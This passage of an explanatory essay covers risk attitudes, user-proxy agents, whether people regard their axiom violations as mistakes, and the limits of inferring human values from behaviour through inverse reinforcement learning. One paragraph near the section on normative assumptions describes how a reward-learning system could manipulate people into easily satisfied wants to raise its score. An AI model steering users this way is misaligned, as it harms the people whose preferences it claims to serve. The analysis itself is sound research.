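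Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility allows for such caution. It lists the outcomes from worst to best, with utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, and starts from the worst, which the person is sure to get at least. It then adds each improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability *P*ᵢ of doing at least that well:

$$REU=u_1+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,(u_i-u_{i-1})$$

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², improvements count for less than their probability, so the person is cautious. With a utility equal to the payoff, an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth

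$$0+0.5^2\times(100-0)=25$$

She would therefore rather have a sure 40, although the gamble's expected value is 50. In the rescue case, she values the gamble at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 lives, so she saves the one. Someone who used the square root of *p* instead would be adventurous, and would value the gamble over 0 and 100 at about 71.

The weights work much like those of prospect theory, but Buchak uses no reference point and offers the theory as an account of rational choice. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², the theory produces Allais's pattern whenever five million dollars is worth between 1.21 and 2.99 times as much to the person as one million. An agent that chose this way would break the independence axiom, so the broker's trap would work on it unless it kept to a plan.

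### How an agent could acquire a user's risk attitude

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two kinds of agent. A proxy represents its user and copies her risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool has a risk attitude set by its developer, who may offer users several versions to choose from.

Whether an agent should act as a proxy, copying a person's attitude to risk, depends partly on why that attitude matters. Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a very risky bet and wins slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. If her caution was only a way of getting money, she has lost nothing. If she cares about not running such risks, the adviser has harmed her even though the bet paid off, and a proxy makes more sense.

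A proxy could learn her attitude from three kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | How the agent uses it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her past behaviour | Imitates it, or infers the reward behind it | Records may omit the options she rejected |
| Her description of herself | Follows it as an instruction | She may misjudge or flatter herself |
| Her choices between hypothetical gambles | Fits a reward model to them | Her answers vary with the method and the stakes |

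Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on hypothetical gambles, even though they suit the usual methods of training on preferences. In 2002 the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury gave people ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, in which the riskier one improved each time. Someone who cared only about expected value would choose the safer gamble four times and then switch. Between 56% and 81% of participants, depending on the condition, were more cautious than that. People were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money, and raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. In the experiments that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, payment made little difference to whether people broke the axioms, but it evidently affects how cautious they are.

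Which of two people appears more cautious can also depend on how their risk attitudes are measured, so adding a fixed correction to the answers would not solve the problem.

A more direct question seems to work better. Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked about 22,000 Germans how willing they were to take risks in general, and the answers predicted how people behaved in experiments with real payoffs. Willingness to take risks in driving, health, money and other areas correlated at about 0.5, and a single underlying factor accounted for about 60% of the variation, so someone who takes risks when driving may still be careful with money.

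Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a rating from 0 to 10 and using it to assign each user to one of five classes, from most cautious to most adventurous. For an international flight, the agent would get the most cautious users to the airport six hours early, average users three hours early, and the most adventurous users one hour early. It would then adjust to the user's behaviour in each area without applying what it learned to other areas. Clatterbuck and colleagues have not tested the scheme. If the agent runs on a language model, the model's own risk attitude might also affect its choices.

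### Developers' interests and responsibilities

A user's risk attitude may conflict with what the developer is willing to build. Someone who hates being late might want her self-driving car to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, which would endanger other people and expose the developer to lawsuits. Developers can copy the user's attitude within limits, let her adjust a default, offer a few fixed versions, or set one attitude for everybody.

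Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards offering fixed versions, as pension providers do. One of their examples is a set of portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab. In hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014, $10,000 grew to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a largest loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a largest loss of 44%. A developer of travel agents could also publish how many flights each version missed and how long its users waited at the airport. Such records are harder to provide for a proxy, because each user's proxy behaves differently.

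Buchak argues that an agent that doesn't know a user's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious one that is still reasonable. In her example, a driver in a car pool needs everyone's permission to drive with broken seat belts, but not to arrive late because he was fixing them. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that an overcautious financial planner also harms a client, by depriving her of a chance of higher returns. Treating that harm as less serious than a loss of the same size already assumes a strong aversion to risk. A cautious default may do more to protect the developer from complaints than to serve the user.

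Developers also have an interest in making the user responsible for whatever the agent does. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn against this, citing an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected something ahead 5.6 seconds before the crash but alerted the test driver only 0.2 seconds before it. Investigators found that the probable cause was that the driver was distracted by a phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture, but prosecutors charged only the driver. A user who has to approve an agent's plan at the last second may likewise become legally liable without any real control over the risk.

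### One bet and a million bets

How cautious an agent should be also depends on how many decisions it makes. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention a coin flip that wins $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse this bet, although its expected value is $125. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and utility equal to money, the bet is worth −750 + 0.25 × 1,750, or about −$313, so a faithful proxy for someone with these preferences would refuse it too.

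If the same user took 100 such bets, she would gain $12,500 on average and have about a 7% chance of losing money overall. Under the same risk function, the whole package is worth about $7,600, so the proxy should accept it. But if the proxy considers the bets one at a time, it will refuse the last one, however much it has already won or lost. Because it will refuse the last bet, it will also refuse the one before, and so on back to the first. To get its user the package she prefers, the proxy has to plan for all 100 bets together and keep to the plan.

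Suppose a company's agents make a million independent decisions of this kind, one for each of a million users. If every agent accepts, the total gain will almost certainly be between $122 million and $128 million, compared with nothing if they all refuse. Refusing therefore looks like a mistake from the company's point of view, but each user gets the result of only one decision. About half of them win $1,000 each, and the rest lose $750 each. Other users' winnings don't help someone who loses $750 they can't spare, unless the company pools the results and pays everyone about $125.

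The underlying question, which Thoma calls the moral proxy problem, is whether an agent acts for its individual user or for the designers and regulators who control many agents at once. Over 100 independent rescues, always taking the gamble would save 150 people on average instead of 100, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that an agent acting for designers or regulators should maximise the average, while one acting for an individual should be able to share that person's caution. She also sees something unfair in holding users responsible for choices they could not control and that make sense only across many cases.

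In the rescue example, the total is a number of lives, and the public has a strong claim to it. The same is true of Thoma's self-driving car. It has a 0.3% chance of killing one person if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two if it changes lanes. Across 100,000 such cases, staying would kill 300 people on average, and changing lanes would kill 200. The owner's dislike of the accident that kills two is a weak reason to accept 100 more deaths, most of them among people who never chose her car's settings. With the coin flips, users bear their own losses, so each has a much better claim to decide.

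These totals are nearly certain only because the cases are independent. If the million bets all depended on the same coin, the users would have an even chance of losing $750 million between them. Investment agents that run on the same model and buy the same shares could come close to making one shared bet, and a company that treated their trades as a million independent bets would badly underestimate the risk.

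## Whether people regard their departures as mistakes

Designers who want to correct biases and those who want agents to follow expected utility both expect people to be glad when a machine chooses differently from them. A person gains from the correction if she would regard her choice as a mistake once she saw the problem with it, but otherwise the machine has only overruled her.

Whether correcting everybody's choice helps on average depends partly on how many people would disown that choice. Suppose a correction benefits each person who would disown her choice by 1 and harms each person who would stand by it by 3. If 60% would disown it, correcting everybody loses 0.6 per person on average, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Correcting everybody is better than leaving them alone only if more than three quarters would disown the choice. An assistant that can ask first, and corrects only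 the people who disown their choice, gains 0.4 per person on average after subtracting 0.2 for the bother of being asked.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa calls a way of choosing irrational for a particular person if she would want to change it after someone explained to her what she was doing. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), only a handful of experiments have tried to apply this test since he called for them in 2010.

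### Arguing with people who break the axiom

The statistician Leonard Savage made both of Allais's choices when he first saw them, even though together they violated the sure-thing principle, his own theory's version of the independence axiom. After working through the hundred-ticket argument, he still took the certain million in one choice but switched to the safer gamble in the other, and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". Allais knew the same argument but did not consider the original choices a mistake.

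In the 1960s the decision theorist Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives similar problems and discussed their answers with them. Many came to accept the axioms, but they could probably tell which answers he preferred.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried to remove that pressure in 1974. After their participants answered Allais's problem, those who had violated the axiom read an argument for obeying it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument for violating it. When they all chose again, violating the axiom was still the most common pattern. For decades, economists took this as evidence that the violations reflect what people want.

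The result may overstate or understate how many people regard their choices as mistakes. A participant who sticks to her answer may have understood the argument and rejected it, but she may also have failed to follow it or dislike admitting a mistake. Some people who change their answers would have done so without the argument. The participants who compared kidney patients departed from their usual answer to a contested question about one time in seven. If someone's usual answers are Allais's two choices and she wavers that often on each, then when asked again she will change exactly one answer, making the pair consistent, about a quarter of the time (2 × 1/7 × 6/7 = 0.24). An experimenter who counted all such changes as corrected mistakes would therefore count many even without presenting an argument.

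### Letting people choose the axioms

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, started from the axioms instead of the gambles. Their laboratory experiment had three stages:

1. Participants read general rules for choosing, such as transitivity and independence, and said which ones they wanted their own decisions to satisfy. They had a financial reason to answer seriously, because the computer might apply a rule they had picked to choose a gamble for them.
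2. They chose between gambles, some of which could conflict with those rules.
3. Where a choice conflicted with a rule they had picked, the experimenters showed them the conflict and let them reconsider.

People might endorse any rule an experimenter shows them, so the list also included rules that contradicted the axioms. Participants picked these far less often.

Many participants wanted to follow the axioms and changed their gambles to fit. The 2019 working paper had made the stronger claim that a majority did so, and concluded that most of the violations in the sample were mistakes. Even a majority would not justify correcting everybody if people mind being overruled much more than they mind their own errors, as in the calculation above.

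In a shorter online experiment, the mistakes correlated with how long people took to answer and with measures of their cognition. This is some evidence that the revisions reflected something about how people had reached their first answers, and not only politeness towards the experimenters.

What a participant does at the third stage suggests how an assistant should treat her.

| When she sees the conflict | Likely reading | What an assistant should do |
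|---|---|---|
| She changes the gamble and keeps the rule | The choice was a mistake | Apply the rule to similar choices |
| She drops the rule and keeps the gamble | The choice expresses a preference | Leave the choice alone |
| She keeps both | She sees no real conflict, or doesn't care about it | Ask before changing anything |

*The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, a conference abstract for a study that builds on this experiment, also counts an axiom violation as a mistake if the participant then revises her gambles to comply with the axiom.

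These participants may have given way, when Slovic and Tversky's mostly had not, partly because they endorsed the principle before making their choices. Most people find it awkward to be caught contradicting a rule they have already endorsed. Independence sounds almost trivial when stated generally. Its opponents object to what it implies in particular cases, so a person who endorses it before seeing Allais's problem has agreed to something without knowing its consequences. Slovic and Tversky's participants made their choices before anyone mentioned a principle, so they were already committed to those choices when they heard it.

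*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* contrasts the two designs and notes that both involve some "education" or "preaching". Neither design therefore shows what people would conclude on their own. Steven Humphrey and Nadia-Yasmine Kruse are the main recent advocates of confronting people directly with their choices. For *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (2024), they preached the sure-thing principle to 147 participants, whose choices between Allais-type gambles had real payoffs.

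### What the explanation adds

An explanation can also give people a new reason to choose differently. Savage's tickets tie the two options in each choice to the same draw, so they aren't a neutral way of displaying the gambles. Suppose someone takes the 10% chance of five million over the 11% chance of one million. If each gamble has its own draw and she wins nothing, she will never know whether the other gamble would have paid. But if both depend on the same hundred tickets, she may draw the one that pays nothing in her gamble and learn that it would have paid a million in the other.

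A person who wants to avoid that discovery could reasonably take the bold gamble when the draws are separate and the safe one when they are shared. If an experimenter switched from one display to the other, the person would seem to correct a mistake when they had only responded to a new fact. The framing study therefore varies how clearly participants can see which payoffs go together, in order to distinguish mistakes caused by imprecise perception of the probabilities from preferences such as avoiding regret.

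Results for one axiom also don't carry over to another. Someone who has accidentally chosen a gamble that is worse in every respect will usually want to undo the choice, whatever she thinks about independence. Allais accepted the rule against choosing such gambles but rejected independence. If 90% of people revised their violations of one axiom and 30% revised their violations of the other, the average of 60% would be wrong for both, and an assistant that relied on it would override the 70% who stood by their violations of the second axiom.

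### Errors that look like risk preferences

Another way to find mistakes is to take the risk out of a gamble and see whether people still value it as if it were risky. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value ordinary gambles, such as a 10% chance of $25, and "mirrors" of them, such as 10% of $25 for sure. This mirror always pays $2.50, but participants have to work that out. Because it involves no risk, a person's attitude to risk can't justify valuing it at any other amount.

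People nevertheless showed the main patterns of prospect theory when valuing mirrors, often as strongly as when valuing gambles. They behaved as if they were overweighting small probabilities and showed loss aversion, although the mirrors involved no probabilities and no possible loss. Loss aversion here could mean giving too much weight to amounts that are subtracted. For example, a mirror that added half of $30 and subtracted half of $20 would pay $5 for certain. Someone who gave the subtraction 2.25 times its proper weight would value the mirror at 15 − 22.50, or −$7.50, and turn down the $5.

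The participants who showed these patterns most strongly with mirrors also tended to show them with gambles. Oprea therefore thinks that much of the behaviour prospect theory describes comes from the difficulty of the calculation. If so, the patterns are errors that people have good reason to want corrected.

In a comment with the same title, Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants had made errors on questions testing whether they understood the instructions. Their answers were very noisy, and they violated stochastic dominance 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. The remaining quarter mostly valued the mirrors at the amount the mirrors paid.

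Data Colada, a blog on research methods that Simonsohn co-writes, adds that Oprea's paper does not explain how complexity would lead people to the valuations that prospect theory predicts. One simple possibility is that someone who finds the sum hard shades her answer towards the middle of the scale. If she gives a weight of 70% to the correct answer and 30% to the midpoint of $12.50, she values the mirror of a 10% chance at $5.50 instead of $2.50, and the mirror of a 90% chance at $19.50 instead of $22.50, so she appears to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

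Confusion among a minority of participants has the same effect on the average. If 70% of people answer correctly and the other 30% pick any number between 0 and 25 at random, the average answers are again $5.50 and $19.50, but the median answers are still correct. Similar averages for gambles and mirrors therefore can't show whether most people misjudge complicated payments a little or a minority didn't understand the task.

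Oprea's best reply is that the correlation is about as strong among the participants who made no errors in training, so confusion about the instructions can't be the whole explanation. Dropping the other three quarters could also hide a real effect of complexity, because people who find the instructions hard may be the same people who find gambles hard. But the critics' main point still holds. If people who understood the task valued the mirrors correctly but departed from expected value with gambles, some of their behavior with gambles was a response to risk.

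In his reply to Data Colada, Oprea also denies having rejected prospect theory. He regards it as a description of behaviour, and says that economists have long been ambivalent about what it describes. A financial adviser needs to settle that question only if it chooses for its clients rather than just predicting their choices.

If complexity explains the client's choice, the adviser should do the calculation and show her the result, or act on it. If she dislikes risk, the adviser should respect her caution. An adviser can often find out which applies by making the question simpler. Suppose a client pays $80 to insure a $600 phone. The adviser could tell her that out of 100 customers like her, 95 will get nothing back and five will receive a new phone, so together they pay $8,000 in premiums and receive $3,000 in payouts. If she then drops the policy, she had probably misjudged the odds. If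 she keeps it because she couldn't afford to replace the phone, her choice was not a mistake.

Even if the complexity explanation were entirely correct, it would not make expected value the right standard. A client who calculates perfectly may still be cautious about money, as Bernoulli allowed. A preference can also have the same psychological causes as an error without being an error. For example, a dislike of subtraction might lead someone to misprice a mirror and to refuse a bet. She would correct the price at once, but she might still defend her refusal after an hour's thought.

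### The inner rational agent

The experiments assume that a person has some standard to correct her choices towards. Welfare economists often make the same assumption when they treat departures as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences people would have acted on if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification. They argue that it relies on an implausible picture of the mind, in which a perfectly rational agent with stable preferences sits inside each person and a faulty psychological shell distorts its instructions. AI designers who look for a reward function behind biased behaviour are open to the same criticism.

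The objection is easiest to see with a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the counter. He knows what both foods are, where they are and what they do to him. An economist might say that he really prefers one and that the display misleads him, but it is hard to find a false belief or faulty inference behind his choice. With a better memory and unlimited powers of reasoning, he might have exactly the same desires, and they might still depend on the display. Good reasoning can turn preferences into decisions, but it need not make those preferences stable across every context.

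Infante and colleagues' objection doesn't count against every correction. The roulette player who thought red was due had a false belief, and so does anyone who thinks that a mirror of a $2.50 payment is worth $5.50. The objection applies where the only sign of error is that a person's choices are inconsistent. In those cases, Infante and colleagues think policy should help people choose for themselves rather than try to satisfy purified preferences. In his reply, the philosopher Daniel Hausman doubted, among other things, that purified preferences need the psychological basis that Infante and colleagues demand. They acknowledged in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that he does not fully endorse the approach they were attacking.

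*The Econ within or the Econ above* separates two meanings of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how someone reasons, and it leads naturally to the image of a perfect reasoner trapped inside each person. Structural rationality concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. In this second sense, a person's corrected preferences can be a coherent version of the attitudes they already have, even if that version was not in their head all along.

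Someone who has made both of Allais's choices can make them consistent by changing either one. Savage gave up the 10% chance of $5 million for the 11% chance of $1 million, which lowered his expected winnings from $500,000 to $110,000. He could instead have kept that gamble and given up the certain $1 million for a gamble with an expected value of $1.39 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Either change satisfies the axiom, which gives no reason to prefer one over the other. A person could also keep both choices and count their disappointment as part of the outcome.

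An algorithm that picked one of these for her would be making a choice that she hadn't made. Nielsen and Rehbeck's method avoids this by letting the participant herself decide what to change, an advantage that doesn't depend on there being an inner agent. Her revised choices may reflect a preference she formed only when she saw the conflict, but that preference can still be a better guide to what she wants than the pair of choices she has just rejected. The customer in the cafeteria could likewise decide that he wants to be someone who eats fruit, and he might well then welcome an assistant that ordered it for him.

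### Instructions and intentions

Someone who would consider their own choice a mistake may still not want a machine to change it without asking. In robotics, the question is whether a machine should follow "our instructions or intentions", a phrase from the title of a 2026 conference paper by Tiffany Horter and colleagues.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes a theoretical case for acting on people's intentions. It shows that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. Suppose a passenger tells her car to take either the motorway or the coast road, and a Boltzmann model with β = 1 describes her orders. If one road is worth 1 more to her than the other, she names the better one 73% of the time, so an obedient car takes the better road 73%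 of the time. A car that remembers her orders can do better. After three orders for the motorway and one for the coast road, it calculates an 88% chance that the motorway is better, so it would take the motorway even if her latest order was for the coast road.

The refusal is right if she misspoke but wrong if she wants to see the sea today, which a model with fixed rewards cannot represent. Milli and colleagues study what happens when the robot has the wrong idea of what the person cares about or how rational she is. They find that the robot's advantage can disappear, and suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side of obedience. Changing an order because of an inferred bias requires trusting both the model of the bias and the inferred reward.

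People also care about who decides. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked people about robots doing household tasks. Participants' sense of being in control depended mainly on whether the robot acted autonomously and whether a third party helped program or operate it. A robot that users had programmed themselves preserved that sense well, even though it acted on its own. When the risk was high, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies, people preferred robots that put the user's control first significantly more strongly.

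This is a problem for any assistant that corrects mistakes, because corrections are most valuable when the stakes are high, which is also when people most want to keep control. One solution may be to let users set the rules themselves, as they did with the robot they programmed. A client could tell her adviser in advance which errors to fix, just as Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants picked their rules. For example, she could tell it never to let her buy insurance that pays back less than half of what she puts in. If the adviser enforced this rule against her later order, it would be following both her instruction and her intention. She should be able to cancel the rule, but perhaps only after a day's delay, because otherwise it will fail whenever she is most tempted to break it.

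### A better test of reflection

The existing experiments mostly involve small sums, and participants reconsider their choices within minutes, often after the experimenter has given them an argument to read. A more informative experiment would use decisions that people already have to make, about a pension or a health insurance policy, and give them several weeks to reconsider.

Participants would make their choices and then read a neutral description of where those choices conflict with an axiom. One group would also read equally long arguments for the axiom and for the departure, written by people who believe them. Another would see the conflict without any arguments, and a third would just answer again. Everyone would reply privately and could change either choice, reject the axiom or leave everything as it was. The final answers would take effect.

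The group that simply answers again is essential for comparison. If 24% of its members became consistent, and 30% of those who had read the arguments did, reflection would have changed few minds, and an assistant should mostly leave such choices alone. If the second figure were 80%, the assistant would have a good reason to raise the matter with its user, though still not to act without her. The researchers should also ask everyone again some months later. A person who revises her choice but wants the original back months later has not disowned the original, and an assistant that had stored only her revision would keep correcting a choice she meant.

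## Whether values can be separated from biases, and what a wrong model costs

Nielsen and Rehbeck could ask people which of their choices were mistakes. An algorithm that only observes behaviour has to infer them. A person's behaviour depends on both what she wants and how she turns her wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observed behaviour can separate the two without further assumptions.

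### One choice, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann call the link between wants and actions a planner. It takes a reward function *R* and returns a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The Boltzmann model is one planner, and a short-sighted person has another. An observer who knows the policy has to find a planner *p* and a reward function *R* such that

$$p(R)=\pi$$

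Suppose the diner described earlier now goes to the donut shop every day and never to the vegetarian café. At least three pairs fit.

| Reward for donuts | Reward for the café | How she plans | What an assistant should order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes the option with the higher reward | Donuts |
| −1 | 0 | She takes the option with the lower reward | The café's food |
| 0 | 0 | She goes to the donut shop by rule, whatever the rewards | Anything |

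All three predict the same lunch every day, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. The same problem arises for any behaviour. An observer can assign a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and she then counts as perfectly rational. The same behaviour counts as perfectly perverse if the observer reverses the signs of the rewards, because she then always chooses the option with the lowest reward.

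Every possible reward function is consistent with the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. A machine that makes no assumptions about how people plan also has no safe choice. Whatever it does, there is a reward function it can't rule out under which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

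The Boltzmann model contains the same ambiguity. It multiplies the reward by β, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. The diner chooses donuts 95% of the time if they are worth 1 more than the café and β is 3, or if they are worth 1 less and β is −3. Researchers avoid the problem by requiring β to be positive, but they assume this about people rather than learn it from the choices.

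The perverse diner is an implausible explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a case with two plausible ones. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two missing tens. That is unlikely, but he is betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think, based on his confidence, that he will. These explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions, and in both she acts sensibly on what she believes.

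### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces everything the diner would ever do has a million lines. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour also reproduce it when run together, so the pair can't be much shorter than that. The three explanations in the table are only slightly longer than a million lines, so they are among the simplest that fit. The third, for example, consists of the million lines, a reward of zero and an instruction to follow those lines.

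The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of her biases would have to include many details like this. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture.

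The problem of reversed values does not depend on the conjecture. Turning any explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward. Even if the true explanation were the shortest, its opposite would be almost as short.

Program length also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language that expresses the true explanation in a single symbol, but only if they already knew that explanation. Measures of simplicity that include a program's running time don't solve the problem either.

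Real reward-learning systems rely on many assumptions besides simplicity, so the theorem does not imply that they will infer reversed values. It does show that no amount of data can replace those assumptions, because the algorithm in the proof already predicts what the person would do in every situation, and those predictions don't determine what she wants.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for the missing assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational.

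The most obvious assumption is that people usually act in ways that serve their goals. This rules out the perverse diner and the one who wants nothing, but it can't determine whether a diner who eats donuts every day likes them or keeps giving in to temptation. To tell which, the algorithm needs more specific knowledge, such as how temptation works or what she wants in another situation.

The algorithm could also ask her what she values. But under the theorem her answer is more behaviour, and a perverse person would presumably lie, so the algorithm has to assume that what people say is evidence of what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgements of their own rationality change with how the question is presented, and cite Slovic and Tversky's experiment with Allais's problem as an example.

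Another possibility is to look at how a person reaches a decision. If Alice were a computer program, a programmer could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This works only if the programmer knows what the program's variables stand for, which is much harder to work out for the corresponding parts of a brain.

A wrong assumption about how people make choices can give an AI system an incentive to manipulate them. Suppose a system shows someone a manipulative advertisement and infers from her purchase that she likes the product. If the system assumes that people always act rationally, it will treat any behaviour it causes as proof of what they want. It can then raise its score by steering people towards wants that are easy to satisfy.

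### Learning biases from data

A designer could have a neural network learn how people plan instead of choosing from a list of known biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around small maps with rewards and penalties on seven squares. Some discounted future rewards hyperbolically, some planned only a few steps ahead, and some misjudged how often a move would go wrong.

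The researchers assumed that each person planned in the same way on every map. Someone who consistently acts against their own rewards would also fit this assumption, so the researchers added one of two others. In one version of the method, they supplied the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations and inferred the rest. In the other, they supplied no rewards but assumed that people were close to optimal. They first trained a network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted both the network and the inferred rewards to fit the person's behaviour.

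The table shows how much of the available reward a machine would earn by acting on the inferred rewards. The figures are averages over 12 simulated people, half of whom also made random errors. Every method used the same kind of network.

| Method | Share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67.0% |
| Assume the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
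| Learn the planner, starting from a perfect one | 86.4% |
| Learn the planner with neither advantage | 2.6% |

The last method was the best at predicting what people would do but learned almost nothing about what they wanted, so a developer who chose a method by its predictions would have picked the wrong one. One simulated person discounted hyperbolically and failed to foresee her own temptations. When the researchers moved the walls on the maps, this method predicted 71% of her moves, compared with 62% for the method that started from a perfect planner. But a machine acting on the rewards this method inferred would have earned 2.6% of the available reward, compared with 87.5% for the other method.

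Good predictions can mislead chatbot developers too. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites studies in which a reward model's accuracy on familiar kinds of comparisons did not guarantee that a chatbot trained with that model would behave well. The cause may be different, since training can exploit mistakes in an otherwise sound reward model.

Using a network reduced the reward earned, because the network could only approximate good planning. For the simulated person who planned perfectly, an exact calculation earned 98.1% of the reward, while the network that was given some of the rewards earned 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss outweighs the benefit of learning people's biases. Their full results support this only for simulated people who made no random errors. The exact calculation beat both learning methods for all of those people. For some of those who did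 make random errors, it earned less than 10%, and its overall average was 71.9%.

They also acknowledge that assuming the same planner everywhere is a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

### When a small error in the model stays small

Any designer's assumptions about people will be partly wrong, and Chan and colleagues found that a wrong model of a bias can be worse than none. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied when a more accurate model of people leads to a more accurate inferred reward.

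They measured a model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the true probability of each choice with the predicted one. If a person chooses A over B 90% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.8}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2}=0.037$$

A perfect model has a divergence of zero.

The first, discouraging result is that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, an arbitrarily small divergence between a model of their behavior and what they actually do can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a heating dial runs from 0 to 1, and a robot sees someone set it to about 0.73 and infers that she likes warmth. But people who like the cold might choose that exact setting, to 12 decimal places, a billion times as often as the robot's model predicts. They would still choose it only about once in a thousand times,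 so the divergence is only about 0.02. Yet the person who chose that setting is now far more likely to be someone who likes the cold, which is the opposite of what the robot inferred.

This works only because the habit coincides exactly with the action the robot happened to see. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, and prove that a condition called strong log-concavity rules them out. Under this condition, the expected error in the reward satisfies

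$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\,D$$

θ* is the set of numbers that define the true reward function, and θ̃ is the inferred set. *D* is the divergence, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant *c* is the minimum downward curvature of the logarithm of each action's probability as the reward changes.

The condition means that once an action starts to become less likely as a reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Someone who accepts free samples of modest value but grows suspicious of expensive ones would violate it, because as the sample's value rises she becomes less likely to refuse, and then more likely. Hong and colleagues also found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition.

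The guarantee becomes useless when *c* is very small. Suppose A is really worth 1.39 more than B, and the designer assumes a β of 1, which predicts that the person chooses A 80% of the time. Her β is actually 1.58, so she chooses it 90% of the time. With plenty of data, the algorithm infers a difference of 2.20, which is 0.81 too high. If the designer knows that the difference is at most 2.2 in either direction, *c* is about 0.07 and the formula limits the error to about 1. If the difference could be as large as 5, *c* falls to about 0.0009 and the limit rises to about 9, which is more than any error that could occur. The limit is this loose because someone who almost always chooses A reveals little about how much she prefers it.

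### The test with human pilots

Hong and colleagues then tested whether small errors in the model were harmless in practice. They simulated people who overestimated their control over events, neglected the future or were still learning the task. In each case, small errors in the model caused only small errors in the inferred reward.

They also collected data from ten people who played Lunar Lander, a game of steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from how people flew. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an algorithm that modelled them as skilled pilots would infer the wrong position. The researchers trained a network to imitate the ten players. They then mixed its behaviour with that of a near-perfect pilot in different proportions, and used each mixture as the algorithm's model of a person.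 The closer the mixture was to the network's imitation of the players, the more accurately the algorithm located the pad.

This is encouraging, but the algorithm had to infer only one number, and every mixture moved the model directly towards the right answer. A developer without an accurate imitation of people can't improve a model this way. Their changes might improve the model's predictions but make the inferred reward worse, as happened in Shah and colleagues' experiment. Hong and colleagues also assume that a correct model would point to a single true reward, so they don't address Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

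### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in a model leave the inferred reward usable, given unlimited data. They used two standards. The looser one requires the same behaviour to be best under both the inferred reward and the true reward. The stricter one also requires both rewards to rank all other behaviours in the same order, which matters if the machine can't achieve the best one.

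They studied three models. The optimal model assumes that people never make mistakes. The maximum-entropy model resembles the Boltzmann model, but it assumes that the person receives a bonus for behaving unpredictably and considers future bonuses when she plans.

| Model | Errors that leave the best behaviour right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
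| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum-entropy | A wrong size of bonus, and others that are hard to describe simply | A wrong size of bonus |

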